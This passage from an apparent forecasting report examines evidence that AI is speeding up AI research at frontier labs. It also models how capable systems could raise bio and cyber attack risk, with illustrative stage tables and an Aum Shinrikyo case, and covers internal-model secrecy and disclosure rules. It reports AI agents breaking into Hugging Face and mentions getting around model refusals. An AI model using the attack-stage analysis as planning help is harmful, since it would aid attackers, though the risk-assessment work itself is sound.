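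McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress. Five days later, investors were told that Anthropic had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress.

Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admits that criticising redactions could cost it access in future. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

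None of this suggests that METR exaggerated. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and people are more credible when private data changes their minds than when it confirms what they suspected. But METR says the evidence it saw was open to several interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

Anthropic's earlier public statements are a reason to give outsiders access. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated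 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

Most readers would have taken "not yet" two in the public sentence to mean a good deal less than 1.97, although that estimate is strictly below two. The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

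### Chips as a rival explanation

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. He thinks such growth is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas ready to test should buy more chips or reassign some from other uses. He calculates that, under Greenblatt's model, experiment compute at twice its usual level would produce a 1.24-fold acceleration even if AI gave researchers no help.

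His later post considers a case in which AI multiplies researchers' productivity and the company increases its experiment compute by the same factor. The exponents in the model then divide the credit 55 to 45 between labour and compute. Of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, 44 percentage points would go to labour uplift and 36 to compute, so AI would account for less than half of the acceleration.

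But Anthropic may not be able to scale up its compute so easily. Chips are scarce, and the ones it uses for experiments can't serve customers or train the next model. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share gets back to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also relays a comment from a researcher METR interviewed, who felt "no longer bottlenecked on code" and held back only by ideas and compute. That fits Tadepalli's view of compute as an essential complement to labour, but it could also mean that Anthropic hasn't supplied as much compute as its researchers can now use.

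If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, a historian could reasonably say that AI caused the purchase, and arguably the whole acceleration. A forecaster also needs to know how much the acceleration depends on chips, because an acceleration that comes from AI's labour can grow as the AI improves, while one that also needs ever more chips will slow down when chips run short. Tadepalli concludes that governments should consider restricting experiment compute, which would be pointless if labour produced nearly all the acceleration.

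METR saw Anthropic's compute data and may have taken all this into account, but the redactions make it impossible to tell. Tadepalli argues from what a sensible company would do, and he has no figures for what Anthropic did. The share due to AI labour alone could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

Better training methods are another possible cause of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, and an advance of this kind can raise the pace of progress for a year or two without AI speeding up AI research. Such an advance might help explain why METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025.

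Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which he had ruled out as a contender because he assumed that stronger internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then DeepMind's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models did very well on benchmarks, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If uplift from internal models were already decisive, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. DeepMind's success is suggestive, but the company has enormous amounts of compute and may just have started using it better.

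### How much AI helps each researcher

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work. By October the reported speedup had reached 12-fold, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

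Tadepalli shows how implausible such numbers are. In Greenblatt's model, a company whose AI made its researchers even seven times as fast would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or fire 98% of its researchers, than give up that AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement. For a 12-fold uplift, the same formula gives a compute loss of about 95%.

OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind. Its median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or the 40% of headcount mentioned earlier, to use current AI rather than GPT-5.2, as Tadepalli describes the question. We can turn the compute answer into an uplift by asking how much extra labour would make up for the lost chips:

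0.7^(−0.45/0.55) = 1.34

The headcount answer gives a factor of about 1.3 if quadrupling the staff only doubles the speed of research. Tadepalli puts the resulting acceleration at 1.10 to 1.12, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

OpenAI's question probably produces more careful answers, because people have to think about what they would lose. But it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already capable, so the total uplift over working without AI must be higher. GPT-5.2 is still about the right baseline for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025, because it dates from around that time. The more serious problem is that the respondents were OpenAI's researchers, and Anthropic's may get more from their AI or use it differently.

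Several earlier estimates fall between these extremes. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers from February to April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent said AI tools had made them three times as fast, but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question measured value. A person who writes code three times as fast may spend some of the time saved on code that wasn't worth writing before. On one question, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027, which is steady rather than explosive growth.

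Code production is a more objective measure, though a crude one. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines without measuring their quality. Kwa (2026) argued in July that coding agents alone must still have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. For example, if code contributes one third of research output, in the sense that labour contributes 0.55 in Greenblatt's model, then eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or two, times the research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The obvious weakness is the assumption that a line of code has kept its value, because AI can write long programs as easily as short ones.

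The table converts each estimate into an acceleration using the earlier formula, in which software makes up two thirds of progress. The conversion assumes that experiment compute stays at its usual level and does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Evidence | Reported or implied uplift | Resulting acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey of trades, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
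| METR's usage survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Kwa's estimate from merged code | More than 2 | More than 1.3 |
| METR's usage survey, speed | 3 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.9 |

We can also use the formula to work out how much more productive AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers. If AI labour alone accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, they have to be nearly four times as productive as they were in the comparison period. At Tadepalli's 44%, they have to be about 2.3 times as productive. The second figure fits much better with all the evidence except the Slack polls. A fourfold gain is possible at a company with better models than anyone else, but a forecaster who assumes one has to trust evidence that Anthropic redacted.

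METR had been wary of such surveys well before it was invited in. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It also said the report's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By November, this appeared to be happening at Anthropic.

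### An index of easily checked tasks

Even with better surveys, the AECI would still depend, like the time horizon, on tasks whose answers a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend beyond such tasks to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Reinforcement learning favours the same gradable tasks, so a company that improves it will probably see its index rise faster than its models' general usefulness.

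Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. At scores that high, a few badly written questions can greatly change the measured rate of progress. In their November work on new tasks, Kinniment and colleagues said capabilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

The error could also go the other way. METR says growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, according to a German version of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some growth rates had also risen further shortly before the assessment ended. A trend fitted to a whole year would partly hide that rise.

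The focus on checkable tasks matters less for a forecast about AI research, because much of that research is checkable. If someone proposes a cheaper way to train a model, researchers can train one that way and compare the scores. An AI that is good only at checkable work could still speed up its developer a great deal, while people decide which problems are worth the compute. It would not meet the strict reading of OpenAI's goal, which includes choosing the questions.

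### From AI research to everything else

Superintelligence requires much more than automated AI research. METR's assessment concerns progress towards a Superhuman AI Researcher, one of the AI Futures Project's milestones. It contains no evidence on how long it would take to get from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a later milestone that requires matching experts in other fields too.

Tadepalli considers this the main disagreement between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't. The AI Futures Model treats general superiority as another milestone that AI research will eventually reach. Many sceptics accept that AI will automate AI research but expect progress to stall afterwards for lack of data from other fields. Tadepalli finds this generally plausible but hasn't examined it closely. He seems right on the narrower point that someone who believed in such a barrier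 in October had no reason to stop believing in it in November.

The barrier is clearest in medicine. An AI researcher can test a new training method on a small model within hours. A doctor who tries a new treatment for a slow disease may wait years to see whether it works, and a thousand copies of an AI doctor would wait just as long. Courts, negotiations and scientific fieldwork also give slow or ambiguous feedback. Much of what experts know about these areas was never written down, so models can't learn it from text.

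However, human experts show that a mind can learn these jobs from far less data than today's models use. An AI that surpassed people at AI research might well discover a training method that needs as little data as people do. It could also learn from the records of the many doctors and lawyers who already use AI at work. And an AI could outperform doctors without waiting for new medical trials if it made better use of existing ones.

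These replies show how an AI might get past the barrier, but not that it would do so within months. Finding a more efficient training method would itself be a research breakthrough, and nobody knows how hard that is. A forecaster should therefore estimate this step separately. Suppose METR's assessment doubles her probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, from 20% to 40%. If she thinks such a system has a 25% chance of surpassing experts in every field within another year, her probability of both steps rises from 5% to 10%. For a colleague who thinks the last step is 90% likely, the same evidence would raise it from 18% to 36%.

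## From a capable system to a hazardous one in biology and cyber attack

A system that outperforms experts on tests of biology or hacking could still be a long way from causing harm. Someone has to want to misuse it, get access to it, obtain whatever else the attack needs, carry out every part of the attack and get past the people trying to stop it. A benchmark score is evidence about only some of these stages.

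A forecaster can estimate the hazard from a capable system by listing the stages of an attack, estimating how AI changes the chance of passing each, and looking for the stage that most limits the overall chance of success. The table applies this method to an imaginary group planning an attack, with invented numbers. Each figure is the chance of passing a stage after passing the ones above it.

| Stage | Without AI | AI that plans perfectly | AI that helps with production |
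|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Obtaining materials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hands-on production | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Delivery | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| All four | 0.3% | 0.75% | 1.2% |

Perfect planning multiplies the group's chance of success by 2.5. Production is the limiting stage because improving it could multiply that chance by up to 20, more than any other stage. AI could therefore go from useless to flawless on a benchmark that tests only planning while the group's chance of success stayed below 1%.

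AI can also raise the risk by persuading more people to try. If ten such groups try each year without AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3%. If AI increases the number of groups to thirty, the chance rises to about 9%, even if AI doesn't make any of them more competent.

### A risk model for cyber attack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, published one of the first detailed calculations of this kind in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

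Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states. The categories allow 560 combinations, which the researchers cut to nine by looking at past incidents, removing implausible combinations and consulting experts. In one of the nine, a criminal group uses ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. The model estimates the yearly damage from each scenario:

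expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The researchers first estimated every number for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on incident reports and threat data, and had an expert review each scenario. They tested one reviewer by planting three false figures among 12 probabilities, and he objected to all three.

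To estimate AI's effect, the researchers used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks, because these scores can be measured for any model. They ranked the tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI would be to pass a given stage of an attack, if a particular task were the hardest the AI could solve. The experts did this for about five levels of difficulty and gave a range around each best guess. Their answers link benchmark scores to risk, so a forecaster can use a new model's score to estimate its risk without questioning the experts again. A computer repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a range of possible damage.

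Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, AI models prompted to act as experts made the estimates, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. The models also estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the models'.

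In the model, the AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It apparently reduced expected damage from espionage by top-level state hackers and from ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average, so the reduction may be largely an artefact.

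Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because two sets of estimates can differ tenfold. The model is more useful for showing where experts disagree. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Improving the forecast should therefore probably start with finding out how many more people will attack, and how often.

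The estimates also reflect AI abilities at the time they were made. The model's "state of the art" version assumed an AI that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. A second version assumed an AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks, and estimated much higher risk. Because hacking ability has improved so quickly since then, the second version is probably the better guide to the best AI models of late 2026.

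### What such models miss

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where twenty-two specialists discussed these methods. One of their concerns was how much of the risk the scenarios cover. Nine scenarios are a small part of what attackers might do, so the total is better read as a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which defences to buy first, but it can't show that a model is safe to release.

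They also worried that the stages are correlated, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it. Modelling this properly is hard because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. SaferAI handles part of the problem by making each estimate depend on the previous stage and on a benchmark score.

Defenders also adapt, but SaferAI's model leaves out new defences on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. That may be true for a year or so, but a forecast for 2028 that leaves out defenders' use of AI could easily be too high.

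The hardest problem is checking whether these models are right. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes these models describe have never happened. SaferAI hopes to predict the results of future uplift studies before they are run, which would test some stages. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the damage but the same defence prevents the most damage in each, a defender can still act on that result.

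### Novices in a laboratory

Biology has no shared catalogue of stages like ATT&CK, and the findings depend heavily on which stage the researchers tested. AI helps a great deal with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a series of hard problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks had a comparison group of experts with the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

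The effect was much smaller in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

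Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose a forecaster had thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A trial that finds no significant effect should lower her probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. If she had considered a tripling instead of a doubling, her probability of it should fall from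 50% to about 22%.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more participants with AI than without reached the step. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but it uses far more of the data than a comparison based on nine successful people.

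Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that text can't. People with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Using AI more didn't predict success on the one task where the researchers could test this.

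The trial suggests that laboratory work was the bottleneck for novices in 2025, and that AI hadn't helped them much with it. The fourfold gain on computer problems doesn't mean that novices are four times as likely to complete the whole process. But only about 6% of people pass the laboratory stage, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the risk could grow quickly if AI gets better at teaching practical skills.

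### Why the trial can't settle the question for 2026

The models in the trial were about a year older than the best models of summer 2026. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people are getting more practice at using AI. Automation could also replace some of the manual skill. In one test from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software, a 2025 OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. So AI can do part of the hands-on stage if an attacker has such a robot.

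The trial also studied people with little experience, who may not be the most worrying users. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. But a real group would have to obtain a laboratory and supplies, which Hong and colleagues provided, and combine the tasks into one complete project, which participants weren't asked to do.

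Newer trials haven't filled the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, another developer's model. Participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the company judges that its models have reached the first, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could help expert teams create new weapons that might do far more damage than past catastrophes. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without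 safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below CB-2.

CB-1 seems hard to reconcile with the trial, since its phrase "basic technical training" describes many of the participants fairly well. The difference in models explains some of the conflict, but probably not all of it. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials on acquiring biological weapons found notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model, but it made no clear difference to whether they finished.

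Anthropic may still have been right to act. A company that waits for proof of uplift at every stage would learn only after an attack that it had waited too long, whereas unnecessary safeguards mostly cost money and annoy legitimate researchers. A forecaster doesn't have this reason to lean towards caution, so she should treat CB-1 as good evidence that AI helps with knowledge and planning, but weaker evidence that a novice with AI could produce a weapon.

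### Cyber attack is easier to test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, can come much closer to testing a whole cyber attack. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

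If every step were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean a 96% chance of passing each step. Raising that to 98% would lift the chance of finishing to 52%. Small gains in reliability at each step can therefore greatly raise the chance of finishing a long attack, and models can go from never finishing to often finishing within a generation or two. Ten attempts are too few to measure the chance of finishing precisely, though, and it could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

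A test like this replaces many separate guesses with one measurement. The attack is software acting on software, so the test can use the same kinds of programs and flaws found in a real network. Testers can easily repeat attempts and see whether the attacker has taken control. Nobody could run the equivalent test in biology, because the last stages would require making a weapon and using it.

AISI's network left out an important stage, because it had no defenders watching for intruders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. If defenders at real companies stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a 30% success rate would fall to 15%. An attacker could make up for that by trying more companies.

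Real incidents can provide evidence that is unavailable from simulations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that AI could get into a working company's systems. Biology has had no comparable incident.

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had first treated a model as High only seven months earlier. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The classification is a much stronger claim than a high benchmark score, although OpenAI made it itself.

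A Critical model causes harm only if someone misuses it or it acts harmfully on its own. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Access is therefore now the limiting stage for most would-be attackers. That could change if someone steals the model or gets around its refusals, or if a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download.

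### Aum Shinrikyo

A method for predicting attacks should work on past cases, and Aum Shinrikyo is the obvious one to try. Aum was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, publicly predicted an apocalyptic war. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, a lot of money and members with scientific training. It tried to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve agent, sarin, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands.

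A forecaster who looked only at aims, money and staff would have given both programmes the same chance, because the same group ran them. To explain why their results differed, she would have to look at the later stages. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues studied those stages in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly by interviewing members in prison.

| Stage | Biological programme | Chemical programme | Would AI help? |
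|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining a harmful agent | Failed, or nearly so | Succeeded | Probably, with knowledge and spotting mistakes |
| Producing it | Poor results | Worked on a small scale, but the planned factory never worked properly | Somewhat, and more for trained staff |
| Delivering it | Failed | Crude, but deadly | Somewhat, though practical testing would still take time |
| Avoiding the police | Succeeded for years | Fear of a raid led to a rushed attack | Little |

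Danzig and his colleagues stress tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down. Aum's chemists had more of it than its biologists. Aum's organisation also caused trouble because it valued devotion over competence, and followers rarely give frank progress reports to a leader who claims divine insight.

AI would probably have helped Aum most by catching the biologists' mistakes. A knowledgeable, always available adviser might have told them something was wrong years before they worked it out. The novice trial may understate this benefit, since Aum's scientists knew enough to ask better questions than most of the trial's participants. AI might also have let Aum manage with fewer specialists, and so fewer people who could talk to the police. It is less clear that AI would have fixed the organisation's problems, because Asahara could have ignored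 a machine as easily as a frightened subordinate. And if Aum had used a model that runs on a company's servers, the company could have noticed the misuse.

Modest help at each of several stages can greatly raise a group's chance of passing all of them. Suppose a group like Aum has a 20% chance of passing each of the first three stages, and so a 0.8% chance of passing all three. If AI doubles the chance at each stage to 40%, the group's chance of passing all three rises eightfold, to 6.4%, although it is still more likely to fail than pass at any given stage. A trial that measured only one stage would show a doubling, which might look reassuring but would miss most of the increase.

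Aum is a single case, and it is easy to pick the right stages once we know which ones failed. Danzig and his colleagues were wary of taking comfort from the failures, and compared groups like Aum to a game of Russian roulette in which many chambers turned out to be harmless but some were loaded.

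## Allowing for secrecy

Outsiders measure AI progress on the models they can access, but developers keep better ones to themselves for a while. A forecast based on public models will therefore usually date a milestone too late for the company that reaches it first. Allowing for these unreleased models, which certainly exist, mostly means moving the date some months earlier. There may also be projects that outsiders know nothing about, or that are much larger than they appear. A forecaster has to estimate how likely such a project is before allowing for it.

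### What an internal lead does to a trend

The internal lead is how far a developer's unreleased models are ahead of the best models the public can examine. If OpenAI's staff get each model four months before everyone else, today's best public model shows what the company could do four months ago. METR's results for GPT-6 Astra implied that the public trend would reach a month-long 50% time horizon in April 2027. With a four-month lead, OpenAI would have such a model in December 2026.

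Subtracting the lead from every estimate would be a mistake. The May 2029 date for the loose reading of OpenAI's goal already includes at least part of the lead, because it came from the success rates of agents inside OpenAI, where researchers have access to unreleased models.

Secrecy can also hide a change of pace. The public trend is roughly the internal trend delayed by a few months. If progress is steady, forecasters only need to correct for that delay. If progress is speeding up, the internal trend is already steeper than the public one, and outsiders won't see the change until the company releases its newer models.

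Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose in this way during the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a figure of 1.5 or more. Counting unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to METR's 1.9, which makes the slope about 12% steeper. The table applies that 12% correction and a four-month lead to a capabilities index that rises by 14 points a year.

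| | Goal 21 points above the best public model | Goal 60 points above it |
|---|---|---|
| Public trend | 18 months | 51 months |
| With the lead | 14 months | 47 months |
| With the lead and the steeper slope | 12.5 months | 42 months |

The lead shortens either forecast by four months. The steeper slope shortens the forecast for the nearer goal by another month and a half, but the one for the distant goal by another five months, so a forecaster interested in superintelligence should worry more about the slope.

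The 12% is uncertain, though. METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 easily includes the older estimate of 1.7, and Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also relied on the company's records and did not try the unreleased models itself. The correction may not apply to other developers either. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

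A forecaster should date every model by the same event, because mixing events can make steady progress look like acceleration. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Suppose a company's models steadily gain 14 points a year, and a forecaster dates the newest by staff access but all the earlier ones by public release, which comes four months after staff access. The last year's gain will appear to have taken eight months, a rate of 21 points a year.

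### How long the lead is

The best evidence on the length of the lead is the delay between a company having a model and releasing it to the public. The two oldest cases in the table come from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*.

| Model | What the gap runs from | Gap before public release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | End of pretraining | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | The period in which OpenAI kept it secret | 10 months |
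| Anthropic's Claude Mythos | First use by employees, February 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| "Model 2", METR's codename for an Anthropic model | End of training, July 2026 | At least 3 months |

These gaps measure different things. OpenAI still had months of training and testing to do after it finished pretraining GPT-4, so its staff had a finished system for less than seven months. First use by employees is a better starting point for a forecast about automated research, because a model can only speed up research once researchers have it.

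Model 2 was one of the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The Indian Express adds that METR found an unreleased model from 2022. A company may never release a model because it is dangerous or disappointing, or because a better one came along, so a long gap doesn't prove that the model was especially good.

Redwood Research thinks that company staff no longer learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do, because competition forces developers to release models soon after testing them. Insiders can also be surprised by their own products, as nearly everyone at OpenAI apparently was by ChatGPT. The argument from competition is sensible, and recent gaps between testing and release are shorter than those for GPT-4 and o1. But in 2026 companies began to hold models back for safety reasons, which tends to give insiders a longer lead. Outsiders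 also forecast badly this year. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

An allowance of two to five months seems reasonable for a leading developer in late 2026. The same allowance represents more capability when progress is faster. With a four-month lead, the internal model can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as the public model can if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and 2.2 times as long if it doubles every 3.6 months.

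AI companies can also get more out of a publicly available model than ordinary users do. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that these companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. His figure is rough, but OpenAI's spending makes it believable. The agents used by its median researcher cost about 3,600 times as much per day as a $20 monthly subscription, and at the 90th percentile they cost about 35,000 times as much. A rich customer could buy the same amount of use, so this advantage isn't secret, and it misleads only forecasters who judge a model by what it does for a subscriber.

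The company itself may not know how good its newest model is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the internal use of AI, notes that developers publish test results around the time of release, but says it is unclear whether models used only inside a company get the same tests. If they don't, staff may find out what a model can do only when something goes wrong.

### What developers have to disclose

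Laws could shorten the period in which only the company knows. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and to send the state a summary every quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers internal use, will apply to developers there from January 2027.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined both laws as they stood in January 2026. The summaries are confidential and contain conclusions about risk without the test results behind them. Neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before some duties apply, and neither assigns an independent body to check the company's reports. New York requires developers to register themselves but not their models.

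The EU's Code of Practice calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. But Kwon and Casper write that the developer owes this detailed report only when it puts the model on the market. A company that keeps a model internal mostly has to show its general safety framework. A forecaster who reads only public documents therefore learns almost nothing about today's best model from any of these rules.

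Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list that would help her much more. It includes:

- scores on a few public benchmarks of AI research ability
- how an internal model is related to the released ones
- any sudden jump in an area such as hacking
- the share of the company's own AI use that goes to internal models

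That last item is useful because a company that moves chips from customers to its own agents is probably getting more research out of them. They suggest reporting scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 90-day-old score understates it by a factor of 1.8, so the reports would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Charnock and colleagues admit that such reports could alarm competitors into speeding up, and they would give the most sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. That is probably the right compromise for safety, but public forecasters would still lack those details.

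Outsiders have so far learned more from voluntary disclosure than from the law. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI wants developers to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. But companies choose what to reveal and can withdraw from any of these arrangements. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki published pretraining data on OpenAI's internal models and said that AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027. A key metric had fallen to 0.732 for one unreleased model, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The figure confirms that OpenAI has a better model than its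 public ones, but nobody outside the company can easily convert it into a time horizon or a date.

### How a hidden project might show itself

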